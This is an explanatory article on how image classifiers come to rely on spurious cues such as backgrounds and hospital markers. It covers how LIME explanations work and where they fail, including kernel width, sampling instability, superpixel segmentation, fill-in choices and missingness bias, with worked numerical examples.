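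Not all of this is error. The test requires checking that each edit changed only the intended finding, and many edits changed more. When the researchers requested oedema, an enlarged heart also appeared in 92% of cases, and when they requested other conditions, it appeared in 35 to 50%. A classifier that raised its cardiomegaly score on those images may have been correct. Unintended changes do not explain as well why a hernia score would rise after oedema is added, since the readers seldom saw medically unrelated findings in the edited images.

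### Removing pieces from a vision transformer

Blacking out a region puts something new in the picture, namely a black shape. A vision transformer, a type of image network that works on a list of small patches, allows a cleaner removal, because it can run on a shorter list. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, used networks that divide each picture into 196 patches, called tokens. They removed one token at a time and measured its influence as

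Δₖ = ŷ − ŷ₋ₖ

where ŷ is the network's confidence in the correct class for the whole picture, and ŷ₋ₖ is its confidence without token k. They then divided the largest influence outside a hand-drawn box around the object by the largest influence inside it. A ratio above 1 means that the single most important patch lies outside the box.

On 26,317 ImageNet photographs that all three networks classified correctly, the average ratio was 0.64 for a network trained on labels. It was 0.68 and 0.35 for two networks of the same design that had first learned from unlabelled pictures by different methods. The training method therefore affects how much a network relies on the surroundings, even when the design and predictions are the same. Some of the high ratios came from watermarks.

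The box only approximates the core features. Among the classes with the highest ratios were ping-pong balls and ice-hockey pucks, which can be as small as a single patch, so a network that recognises them by the table or the rink may have few other cues to use. The method can also understate reliance on the background. If snow covers a hundred patches, removing one leaves the same information in the other ninety-nine, so the influence of each can be close to zero even if the prediction depends on the snow. The method is therefore better suited to finding a small cue, such as a watermark, than a background spread over many patches.

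### Testing at another hospital

Testing a classifier on images from another source can expose a cue that nobody has thought of and, unlike the tests above, requires no idea of where the object is. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, trained a network on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and from Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York. Pneumonia was present in 1.2% of the first group and 34.2% of the second. The network's AUC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from a third, Indiana University.

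The researchers also found that a network could tell almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. Ranking the X-rays from the two training sources by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. A network could therefore come close to its high score by recognising the hospital, though this does not prove that it did.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) described a more extreme case in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*. The X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19 came from different sources, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease. The classifiers were nearly perfect on held-out images and much worse on images from other hospitals. Heatmaps and generated images suggested that the classifiers relied on text markers and the position of the patients' shoulders, among other things.

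Sourget and colleagues also tested their classifiers on a second public dataset. Those trained on full X-rays had AUCs between 0.56 and 0.72, far below their results on PadChest. Those trained without lungs mostly scored close to 0.5, and most of those trained on lungs alone did about as badly. Both of these groups were trained on masked images but tested on full X-rays, so it is hard to tell whether their low scores come from that change or from the move to a new hospital, where the cues they learned from PadChest might be missing.

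A drop in accuracy at a new site shows that something does not transfer, but not what, because the patients, scanners and labelling methods may all have changed together. Steady accuracy doesn't rule out reliance on a background cue, because the second site may share the cue. For example, pacemakers and enlarged hearts probably occur together in most hospitals.

Another approach is to search a network's internal representations for traces of a suspected cue, which requires neither new sites nor altered images. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) did this for patients' sex, age and race. However, finding such a trace does not show that the prediction depends on the cue.

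### Large pre-trained models

Later networks still depend on backgrounds, even though they train on far more pictures than the networks Xiao and colleagues tested, and some learn from captions instead of a fixed list of labels. *How Far Is Too Far?* describes a test of 35 pre-trained models on 953,862 pictures, each with an object pasted onto one of 260 backgrounds. The researchers ranked each pairing by how different the object was from the one originally there. A bird in place of another bird would rank as close, and a television in place of a bird as distant.

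All 35 models tended to become less accurate as the pairings grew more distant, with accuracy falling by about 9 to 19 percentage points between the closest and the most distant. The average drop was 14.5 points, or 9.9 after the researchers adjusted for the size and position of the objects and for differences in difficulty among cut-outs and backgrounds. The trend also held for CLIP, one of the 35, which learned by matching pictures with captions. When the researchers removed the object and filled in the gap, six representative models still predicted the missing object's class, out of 1,000 possible classes, 13.3% of the time on average.

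The ranking came from the weights of ten image classifiers, so it measures difference as networks of this kind represent it. When the researchers instead ranked the pairings by a dictionary-like hierarchy of words, accuracy did not decline smoothly. On some backgrounds, more often indoor or built-up scenes than natural ones, accuracy rose as the object became less fitting.

The vision transformers made some errors even though many individual patches pointed to the correct object. For one of these networks, the correct class was among the top five predictions in 98.7% of such cases. A classifier that makes an error on an unusual background may therefore have detected the object but given the surroundings too much weight.

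Measurements on unaltered photographs are harder to interpret. CounterAnimals, a set of animal photographs for testing CLIP, is divided into easy and hard groups according to CLIP's own accuracy. The hard group is meant to represent unusual backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) argues that the background may not be the cause of lower accuracy on the hard group, and that high accuracy on the easy group does not show that CLIP used the animal. An animal might be hard to recognise because it is small or partly hidden. The paper introduces a dataset of controlled variants to test 18 versions of CLIP.

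*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) presents a benchmark of 124 spurious patterns for models that answer questions about pictures, and tests 15 models on it. Even the most capable, as of mid-2025, often relied on these patterns. Further training on synthetic examples helped with patterns the models had not seen before but lowered their overall performance, perhaps because the shortcuts had also been producing correct answers.

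## How LIME explains one prediction

Hiding one patch at a time can miss a cue, such as snow, that covers many patches. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) instead hides many regions at once, in random combinations, and fits a simple model to the classifier's resulting scores. It is "model-agnostic" in that it works with any classifier, since it needs only the scores.

### The steps

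Ribeiro and colleagues give one procedure for both text and images:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise. In a text these are words, and in a photograph they are superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Make altered copies of the input by switching off random subsets of the parts. Switching off a word deletes it, and switching off a superpixel covers it with grey or some other fill-in.
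3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its score for the class in question.
4. Weight each copy by how closely it resembles the original.
5. Choose the K parts that best predict the scores, with K small enough for a person to read the result.
6. Fit a weighted linear model to the scores using only those K parts. Its coefficients are the explanation.

XAI Tutorials' *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)* shows how covering parts of a parrot photograph changes a network's score for its predicted class. The score fell from 0.833 to 0.648 when grey covered the parrot's head, while covering less important regions made little or no difference. Most of the altered copies LIME makes of an image hide many regions at once, so the linear model has to separate their effects.

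A photograph with 60 superpixels has about 10¹⁸ possible combinations of visible and hidden regions, too many to try. LIME's default image software instead makes 1,000 copies of the photograph and gives each superpixel in each copy a 50% chance of being hidden, according to *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021). The paper's test photographs had about 60 superpixels on average.

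As a formula, the explanation of an input x is

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the classifier's score for one class, and g is the surrogate, a simple model that imitates f near x. G is the set of allowed surrogates, here linear models, and "argmin" picks the one that makes the bracketed expression smallest. L measures how badly g imitates f, and Ω(g) penalizes g's complexity.

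The loss L is

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over all the altered copies. For each copy, z is the altered picture, which goes into the classifier. Its mask z′ goes into the surrogate and is a list with a 1 for every visible region and a 0 for every hidden one. A linear surrogate has the form g(z′) = w·z′, which adds up the coefficients w of the visible regions. The software also adds a constant. The squared difference is the surrogate's error on that copy, and πₓ(z) is the copy's weight:

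πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

In this exponential kernel, D(x, z) is the distance between the original and the copy, and σ is the kernel width, which controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The original has a distance of 0, so its weight is 1.

The penalty Ω(g) is zero if at most K coefficients differ from zero, and infinite otherwise. Finding the best K regions would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues use Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and sets many coefficients to zero. They relax the Lasso penalty until K regions have nonzero coefficients, then refit those regions by weighted least squares. The second fit is useful because Lasso also shrinks the coefficients it keeps.

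The default image software skips this selection. It fits a ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients, on all the regions and usually highlights the five with the largest positive coefficients.

### A photograph with three regions

Suppose a photograph of a husky has three regions: the animal A, the snow S and the trees T. Each letter is 1 if the region is visible and 0 if it is hidden. Suppose also that the classifier's score for "wolf" is

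0.05 + 0.10A + 0.65S + 0.05T + 0.05AS

The last term is an interaction, which adds 0.05 only if the animal and the snow are both visible. A user of LIME would not know this formula and would see only the scores. With three regions there are just eight masks, so all of them fit in a table:

| Animal | Snow | Trees | Wolf score | Surrogate, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0375 |
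| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.1625 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.7125 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.0875 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.8375 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.2125 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.7625 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.8875 |

If every mask has the same weight, the best linear fit is

g = 0.0375 + 0.125A + 0.675S + 0.05T

The linear model is off by 0.0125 on each score because it cannot reproduce the interaction. The snow's coefficient is 0.675, the difference between the average score of the four masks with snow (0.80) and that of the four without it (0.125). This means that revealing the snow raises the wolf score by an average of 0.675 over all combinations of the other two regions. Revealing the animal likewise adds an average of 0.125, and revealing the trees adds 0.05.

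If the kernel is very narrow, nearly all the weight falls on the full photograph and the three masks that hide a single region. Each coefficient then approaches the drop in score from hiding that region alone, which is 0.15 for the animal, 0.70 for the snow and 0.05 for the trees. For example, hiding only the snow lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.20, and hiding only the animal lowers it to 0.75. The coefficients for the animal and the snow are each 0.025 higher than in the equal-weight fit, because the interaction is present in the full photograph but absent from most of the other masks. The trees are not part of the interaction, so their coefficient stays the same.

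The default image settings fall between these cases. Garreau and Mardaoui report that the software uses the cosine distance, which is 1 − √(1 − s/d) for a mask that hides s of d regions, and a kernel with width σ = 0.25 and 2σ² in place of σ². With three regions, masks that hide one region get a weight of about 0.76, those that hide two get about 0.24, and the mask that hides all three gets almost zero. Ignoring the small ridge penalty, the coefficients are about 0.14, 0.69 and 0.05.

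With equal weights and K = 1, Lasso would keep only the snow, and with K = 2 it would add the animal. Each coefficient is the change in the score when the region's own content replaces the fill-in, not a probability or a share of the decision. The animal's positive coefficient therefore means that the husky itself slightly raises the score for "wolf".

### Choosing which explanations to show

A person who wants to judge the whole classifier has time to read only a few explanations. For this purpose, Ribeiro and colleagues propose *submodular pick*, which selects B explanations that together include as many of the important features as possible. It starts from a table W with a row for each example and a column for each feature. The entry Wᵢⱼ is the absolute value of feature j's coefficient in the explanation of example i. The importance of a feature is

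Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ)

so a feature that helps to explain many examples scores highly. The coverage of a set V of chosen examples is

c(V, W, I) = Σⱼ 1[Wᵢⱼ > 0 for some i in V] · Iⱼ

The factor 1[…] is 1 if at least one chosen explanation uses feature j and 0 otherwise, so a feature counts only once even if several chosen explanations use it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Posting" has an importance of 0.9, "Host" 0.7, "church" 0.6 and "Bible" 0.4. The explanations for two newsgroup posts use "Posting" and "Host", and the explanation for a third uses "church" and "Bible". Choosing either of the first two posts gives a coverage of 1.6. Adding the other would not increase the coverage, but adding the third post would increase it by 1.0. With B = 2, the procedure therefore selects one of the first two posts and the third.

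Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large collection. Submodular pick instead uses a greedy method, repeatedly adding the explanation that raises coverage most until it has B of them. Coverage is submodular, meaning that an explanation adds the same amount or less as the chosen set grows. For a coverage function like this one, the greedy method always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

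The guarantee applies only to coverage, so if LIME's coefficients are wrong, the chosen explanations will be varied but still wrong. The procedure also does not carry over directly to photographs, because the third superpixel in one photograph has no connection to the third in another, whereas "Posting" is the same word in every post. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest matching superpixels by features such as colour histograms, but leave this to later work. Without such matching, someone inspecting the husky classifier has to notice unaided that the highlighted patches are all snow.

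### Strong interactions

The interaction in the three-region example is small, so a linear surrogate fits well. Garreau and Mardaoui analyzed a classifier with a much stronger interaction. It gives a score of 1 if every pixel in a certain shape is bright, and 0 otherwise. When the whole shape lies in one superpixel and the fill-in is black, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1 and the others get 0. When the shape crosses p superpixels, each gets about 1/2^(p−1) with a wide kernel, and the rest still get 0.

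Garreau and Mardaoui consider this reassuring, because only the relevant superpixels get any credit. But the fit deteriorates quickly. With five superpixels, each coefficient is about 0.06, and the surrogate predicts a score of about 0.19 for the original picture, which the classifier scores at 1. A heatmap with five equally coloured patches does not show that hiding any one of them would reduce the score to zero. The coefficients also depend on where the superpixel borders fall. If a sliver of the shape crosses from one superpixel into another, the coefficient of the first drops by half.

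Backgrounds often cause the opposite problem, because several regions carry the same evidence. Suppose that snow fills two regions and the classifier predicts "wolf" if either is visible. Hiding only one does not change the prediction, so a very narrow kernel gives both a coefficient of zero. Weighting all samples equally gives each region a coefficient of 0.5. A narrower kernel describes the effect of small changes to the photograph more accurately, but small changes may not reveal that the classifier relies on a cue spread over several regions, such as snow.

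Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the input. They also note that the presence or absence of individual regions cannot explain some models, whatever surrogate is used. For example, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro" responds to a tone that covers the whole picture.

### Kernel width

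Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, studied the version of LIME for tables of numbers. This version sorts each feature's values into four bins and records whether an altered example falls in the same bin as the original. They tested it on a simple function of ten features,

f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂

which ignores the other eight. With a width of 1, LIME gave x₁ a coefficient of about 11.4, x₂ about −4.1 and the others roughly zero. It found the right features, but the coefficients suggest that x₁ matters almost three times as much as x₂, when their effects are equally large. With a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ disappeared while x₁ kept a nonzero one. Someone reading that explanation would conclude that x₂ has no effect.

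Garreau and von Luxburg's proof explains both results. When f is linear, each coefficient is proportional to the feature's true effect, but the constant of proportionality depends on the width and on where the feature's value lies within its bin. For some features, this constant is exactly zero at a certain width. They know of no principled way to choose the width. If it is too large, the surrogate is fitted to the classifier's behavior everywhere, and if it is too small, only examples in the same bins as the original count, leaving no variation to explain.

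Their analysis assumes normally distributed data and measures distance slightly differently from the software. In a second paper, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, they study the default version and again find coefficients proportional to the true ones for linear functions. For models that divide the inputs into boxes and predict a constant in each, they find artefacts that can mislead.

For photographs, Garreau and Mardaoui prove that LIME's coefficients do not depend on the kernel width when the classifier is a linear function of the pixels, so the vanishing feature does not carry over directly. The width matters because of interactions between parts of the image, as in the husky example. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) reports meaningful explanations for linear models and simple decision trees, given enough samples.

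The default kernel is also less local than LIME's name suggests. With 60 superpixels, each hidden with probability one half, a typical copy hides about 30, and fewer than one copy in ten million hides ten or fewer. A copy with half its superpixels hidden still has about half the weight of the original, so the weighting lowers the average number hidden only from 30 to about 29. The resulting coefficients therefore mostly describe what a superpixel adds to a half-covered photograph, which may differ from the effect of removing it from the original.

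### Too few samples

Every run of LIME draws new random copies, so the coefficients vary from run to run. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that they settle on fixed values as the number of copies grows. The number of copies that guarantees a given precision grows in proportion to

d⁷ · e^(4/σ²)

where d is the number of superpixels. Doubling d multiplies it by 128. At the default width the exponential factor alone is about 6 × 10²⁷, so the guarantee is of no use for choosing a realistic number of copies. But it gives a number that is certainly enough, not the smallest that would work. In their tests with simple functions of handwritten digits, five runs with 1,000 copies each came close to the predicted coefficients.

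Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, found much worse results for a network trained on ImageNet. They explained its predictions for 100 photographs with ten random seeds each, and compared the 20 highest-ranked superpixels between runs. With a width of 0.25 and more than 2,000 copies, the average Jaccard index (the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on at least one) was about 0.4, which means that two lists of 20 shared only about 11.

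Tan and colleagues trace the instability to the weights, which Ribeiro and colleagues had expected to make LIME fairly robust to sampling noise. In Tan and colleagues' formula, the squared distance is the number of hidden regions. With 20 regions and a width of 0.25, a copy that hides one region has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and one that hides half of them has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only about two copies in 100,000 hide fewer than two regions. The ridge penalty then outweighs the errors on the copies and pushes all the coefficients towards zero, so the ranking depends on small random differences in the sample.

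Under the cosine distance that Garreau and Mardaoui give as the default, the half-hidden copy would have a weight of 0.5, so the two papers describe very different kernels with the same nominal width. The Jaccard index of 0.4 is therefore good evidence against very narrow kernels, but it may not apply to the software's default settings. In Tan and colleagues' tests, widths of 1 and 5 reduced the problem considerably.

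GLIME draws copies close to the original to begin with, so they need no weights. In the variant called GLIME-Binomial, each region stays visible with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−1/σ²))

and every copy counts equally. Tan and colleagues prove that it approaches the same coefficients as LIME with their kernel, and report stable rankings from 200 to 400 copies.

At a width of 0.25, however, the probability that a region stays visible is about 0.9999999. If the software follows the formula, 400 copies of a photograph with 60 regions would almost certainly all be identical to the original. A surrogate fitted to them would give the same answer on every run without explaining the prediction. The results for larger widths are more convincing. At a width of 1, each region has a 27% chance of being hidden, and GLIME-Binomial still needed fewer copies than LIME for similar stability.

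Another variant, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the input instead of covering regions, so there is no need to choose what to fill them with. But it measures how the score responds to slight noise, which may be a poor guide to what the classifier would predict without the snow.

### Variants from 2025 and 2026

*Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, groups LIME's problems under locality, fidelity, stability and efficiency. Reducing one problem can worsen another. For example, a variant that makes more copies may be more stable but slower. *ABLE* (2025) lists GLIME, CALIME and USLIME among the variants designed to improve the sampling.

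Other variants replace the linear surrogate with a more flexible one. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) introduces HF-LIME and compares it with LIME and another variant, LEMON, on datasets such as Diabetes and Wine. At LIME's default kernel width for tabular data, HF-LIME approximated the classifiers more accurately, and its error varied less. An independent test would be more persuasive, since this comparison comes from the paper that proposes HF-LIME.

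*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) also proposes and tests a surrogate that combines a decision tree with a neural network. This surrogate fitted better than a linear model or an ordinary decision tree on most datasets, though its fidelity score stayed below 0.9 on two of them. All three surrogates were very stable, with most scores above 0.95 out of 1. The paper attributes the near-perfect stability of simpler surrogates largely to their inflexibility. A surrogate that cannot represent what the classifier does can still return the same wrong summary every time.

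These comparisons used tables with far fewer features than a photograph has superpixels, so they do not show which variant is best for images. A flexible surrogate also loses some of LIME's simplicity, because a feature's effect may no longer be a single number.

The stability of LIME's explanations can also vary between inputs to the same classifier. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which applies LIME to energy systems, reports very consistent explanations for fault detection. For predictions of energy use, the explanations varied more near the boundaries between building types.

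### Reporting the fit

A linear regression returns coefficients even when it fits badly, so a reader needs to know how well the surrogate imitates the classifier. The usual measure is the weighted R²:

R² = 1 − Σ πₓ(z)(f(z) − g(z′))² / Σ πₓ(z)(f(z) − f̄)²

where f̄ is the weighted average of the classifier's scores. An R² of 1 means that the surrogate reproduces every score, and 0 means that it does no better than predicting the average each time. In the three-region example with equal weights, R² is about 0.999. For the classifier that needs five superpixels at once, it is only about 0.16. Heatmaps of the two explanations could look equally clear.

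Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, show why this matters for real images. They trained models to predict people's authenticity ratings of 1,367 AI-generated pictures. For each of six pre-trained networks, which they left unchanged, they trained a small network on top, ten times with different random seeds and divisions of the data. These models predict a rating instead of choosing a class, but LIME works the same way on any numerical output.

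Each picture was divided into at most 150 superpixels and copied 1,200 times. In each copy, every superpixel had a 0.7 probability of staying visible, and the picture's average colour covered the hidden ones. A typical copy therefore kept more of the picture than under LIME's defaults. A weighted ridge regression was then fitted, and its R² was recorded.

| Pre-trained network | Mean R² | Lowest and highest R² |
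|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.603 | 0.289–0.820 |
| VGG19 | 0.562 | 0.302–0.787 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.537 | 0.243–0.816 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.478 | 0.274–0.773 |
| ResNet152 | 0.439 | 0.205–0.794 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.437 | 0.226–0.773 |

For EfficientNetB3, the surrogate explained less than half of the weighted variation in the predictions on average. R² also varies widely within each row, so a network's average is a poor guide to whether a particular heatmap should be taken seriously. Re Depaolini and Hasson argue that coefficients from a poor fit cannot count as explanations, so they treat their LIME results with caution.

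The heatmaps were still fairly consistent. For models built on the same pre-trained network, the correlation between heatmaps averaged 0.76 to 0.88. Checking only whether the explanations stayed the same after retraining would not have shown how much the surrogates left out.

Even a better fit did not guarantee agreement with another method. Re Depaolini and Hasson combined all 60 models into an ensemble and explained its predictions by masking squares of three sizes around every pixel, which took several hours per picture. They hoped LIME could replace this procedure. Its surrogates reached an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7, but the heatmaps correlated at only 0.5 to 0.6 with those from masking, and the researchers decided against using LIME for the ensemble. The disagreement does not show which heatmap is more faithful, because masking one square at a time measures something different from hiding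 random sets of superpixels.

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues recommended showing users an estimate of how faithful the surrogate is to the classifier on the sampled copies. That estimate is more trustworthy if it comes from new copies not used in the fit. Even when fitted to 1,200 scores of pure noise, an ordinary linear model with 150 coefficients would reach an R² of about 0.13 on those same scores.

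Two other figures are easy to report alongside the heatmap. One is the surrogate's prediction for the unaltered photograph, shown beside the classifier's actual score, which would reveal the gap between 0.19 and 1 in the five-superpixel example. The other is the range of each coefficient over several runs of LIME. A region whose coefficient changes sign between runs should not appear in the heatmap as evidence for the class.

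## How image regions are chosen and removed

A surrogate's coefficients depend on how the image is divided into regions and what replaces a hidden region, both of which are chosen before the fit. A surrogate can therefore mislead even when it matches the classifier's score on every altered copy. SHAP and many other methods that hide parts of an image depend on the same choices.

### Cutting the image into superpixels

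By default, the LIME package uses an algorithm called quickshift, which treats each pixel as a point in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions for colour and two for position. Quickshift links each point to the nearest one in a denser part of that space, then cuts the links that are too long. Each group of pixels that remains linked forms a superpixel.

SLIC, another common algorithm, uses the same five numbers but starts with centres spread over the picture. It assigns each pixel to the closest centre, moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats. Giving position more weight than colour makes the patches compact, while giving it less weight makes them follow the image structure, according to *plot image*, part of the code for an R version of LIME.

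Neither algorithm uses any information about what the picture shows. If a husky's white chest meets the snow without a clear edge, both can end up in one superpixel. In the three-region example, the animal added 0.10 to the "wolf" score, the snow 0.65, and the two together another 0.05. If they form a single region M, every copy shows both or hides both, and the score becomes

0.05 + 0.80M + 0.05T

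A linear surrogate now reproduces every score exactly, so R² rises from about 0.999 to 1. But the explanation no longer separates the snow from the animal. A classifier that took the whole 0.80 from the animal would get the same coefficients, however many extra copies were used.

The regions depend on the algorithm's settings as well as the choice of algorithm. The LIME package cuts quickshift's links at a distance of 200, according to the code in Snyk's *lime.wrappers.scikit image.SegmentationAlgorithm*. Another implementation, visualime, cuts them at 6 and weighs colour and position differently, so two people who both report using LIME with quickshift may be explaining different regions. The documentation in visualime's *Low-level building blocks* calls the right choice "highly use-case specific".

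### Superpixels on scanned documents

In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (September 2026), Telnoff, Boros and colleagues measured how much segmentation affects LIME's explanations of a document classifier. They trained a ResNet-50 on 320,000 scans from RVL-CDIP, a public collection with 16 types of document, and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which it often confused. They compared quickshift and SLIC with plain grids and with the boxes that text-recognition software draws around printed text. They filled the hidden regions with black.

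To measure consistency, they ran LIME repeatedly on the same page with new random copies and averaged the rank correlation between the explanations. They also recorded the surrogate's R²:

| Regions | Consistency | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 |
| 4 × 4 grid, ignoring the text | 0.975 | 0.508 |
| Text boxes and a 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 |
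| Text boxes and a 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 |
| Text boxes and a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 |

Telnoff and colleagues attribute the better results largely to regions that match the structure of a document. The table supports this only in part, since the most consistent explanations came from a plain grid of 16 rectangles, drawn without regard to the text. Consistency fell steadily as the grids became finer. Much of the difference probably comes from the number of regions, because 16 coefficients are easier to estimate than several hundred. The R² results support text boxes more strongly, and text boxes also did best when the researchers hid and restored regions in order of importance.

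The study's most useful result for finding spurious cues concerns identification codes. Many RVL-CDIP documents carry a printed number that reveals their type, and earlier work found that obscuring it lowers classifiers' accuracy. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 images. When LIME used text boxes as regions, it ranked the code first in 15 of them. When it used SLIC superpixels, the code was among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15. In the other 10, its average rank was about 39 and its lowest was 71, so someone reading only the top of the list would have missed it. The code is small, so SLIC tends to merge it with the blank paper around it or divide it among several superpixels.

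This comparison favours the text boxes, because the 15 documents were chosen using the explanation based on them. Documents in which only SLIC ranked the code first would have been left out. Covering the code alone and recording the change in score would have shown independently which predictions depended on it.

### What replaces a hidden region

A classifier needs a complete grid of pixels, so software cannot delete a patch from a photograph without filling the gap. In the code that Snyk reproduces, the LIME package fills each superpixel with its own average colour unless the user chooses a colour. Euranova's *lime* instead sets the hidden pixels to zero.

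The default fill-in works badly on a uniform patch of snow. If the brightness of the patch's pixels runs from 0.90 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.92, then replacing every pixel with that average changes none of them by more than 0.02. The picture looks almost the same, and the classifier still responds to the snow.

Suppose that, in the three-region example, the flat white patch has 95% of the effect of real snow, while the fill-ins for the animal and the trees remove their effects completely. With equal weights, the snow's coefficient falls from 0.675 to about 0.034. The coefficient is about 0.149 for the animal and 0.05 for the trees, so snow ranks last even though it drives the prediction. The surrogate still fits almost perfectly because it correctly describes what happens when flat white replaces snow.

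One way to catch this is to run the classifier on the picture with every region hidden. A high score means the fill-ins have left evidence behind. Here the classifier would still give "wolf" a score of about 0.67, compared with 0.05 if the fill-ins had removed all the evidence.

In *A comparison of methods for generation of perturbed samples for LIME*, Chaves found 12 ImageNet photographs with this problem. In one, a dark tarantula occupies a single superpixel, and filling it with its own average colour left a black spider shape. The classifier's first choice changed to "petri dish", but "tarantula" stayed in its top five. When Chaves used the average colour of the neighbouring superpixels instead, the spider mostly disappeared and no kind of spider remained in the top five.

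Chaves compared several other fill-ins on the same photographs. With a colour picked by hand to match the surroundings, LIME highlighted the object in 11 of the 12. The median colour of the superpixels along the photograph's edge improved on the default in 11. The exception was a band-aid, which is recognisable in any colour. Chaves went looking for failures, so these counts do not show how often the default fails on ordinary photographs. Chaves also judged explanations by whether they highlighted the object, which is the wrong standard for a classifier that relies on the background.

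The fill colours that worked for the tarantula could even be worse for a husky in snow, because the median colour along the edge of a snowy photograph is probably close to white. Hidden snow would stay white, and a hidden husky would become a white patch that the classifier might treat as more snow. These colours hide an object by making it look like its background, so they cannot test whether the background itself is the cue.

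Someone who suspects the snow should therefore choose a fill-in that clearly isn't snow, and preferably try more than one.

### Missingness bias

Filling the region with black or mid-grey would certainly remove the snow, but a half-covered photograph, like the lungs cut out against black, is unlike the images the classifier was trained on. The classifier may therefore respond to the fill as well as to the loss of the original content. The resulting systematic distortion in its predictions is called *missingness bias*.

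Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, illustrate missingness bias with a classifier that detects tumours in brain scans. The classifier correctly labelled one scan "tumour", but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts and left the tumour visible. Masking also pushed predictions towards "healthy" across many scans, even when the researchers avoided masking the central patches where a tumour was most likely to be.

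This distortion also affects LIME's coefficients. If every black patch lowers the "tumour" score by 0.02 regardless of what it covers, every region's coefficient rises by 0.02, and an empty corner of the scan appears to be evidence of a tumour. An equal shift preserves the ranking of regions, but a large patch may distort the score more than a small one, which can change the ranking.

To measure the bias, Sridhar and colleagues compare how often the classifier predicts each class before and after the masking:

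bias = Σ q(c) · log(q(c) / p(c))

The sum runs over the classes, where p(c) is the share of original inputs that the classifier assigns to class c and q(c) is the share of masked inputs that it assigns to that class. If it labels half the original scans and 90% of the masked ones "healthy", the bias is about 0.37. If the shares do not change, the bias is zero. However, the measure does not separate damage from lost evidence, as when a patch covers the tumour and "healthy" becomes a reasonable answer.

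Earlier remedies included retraining the classifier on masked inputs and redesigning it to ignore missing parts, as a vision transformer can when it runs on fewer patches. In March 2026, Sridhar and colleagues proposed a much cheaper one, MCal, which leaves the classifier alone and adjusts its output:

R(z) = Wz + b

Here z is the list of raw class scores, before the classifier turns them into probabilities. W is a table of weights and b a list of constants, so a classifier with two classes needs only six new numbers. Training sets these numbers so that the adjusted prediction for a masked input matches the classifier's prediction for the original. The training problem is convex, so the procedure can't get stuck in an inferior solution. Because the bias depends on how much of the input is missing, Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate adjustment for each level of masking.

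They tested MCal on eight medical datasets: three of images, two of written questions and three of tables. They report that it often reduced the bias more than retraining or redesign did, though retraining also worked very well on the brain scans, leaving a bias of 0.00067. On two of the tabular datasets, a model with built-in support for missing values became more biased when it used that support. MCal did not reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs in the three datasets for which they show those results. If six numbers can remove most of the distortion, much of it must be a general shift towards one class rather than a failure to detect what remains visible.

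The evidence that MCal improves explanations is weaker. On the brain scans, LIME and SHAP produced better rankings for the adjusted classifier, judged by whether the top-ranked regions alone preserved the prediction. But that test also runs the classifier on masked scans, where MCal trains it to keep its original answer, so the score could improve even if the ranking did not. MCal also cannot fix a fill-in that leaves the snow in place, because the classifier is correctly responding to snow it can still detect.

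Missingness bias arises without anyone intending it, but a developer can also deliberately build a model so that its explanations mislead.

### Generated fill-ins

An inpainting model, which fills in a missing part of a picture with plausible content, might avoid both problems by removing a region without leaving an obvious hole. LIME-G, an earlier variant of LIME, used the inpainting model DeepFill. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, July 2026) introduced LILI, which uses the newer model LaMa.

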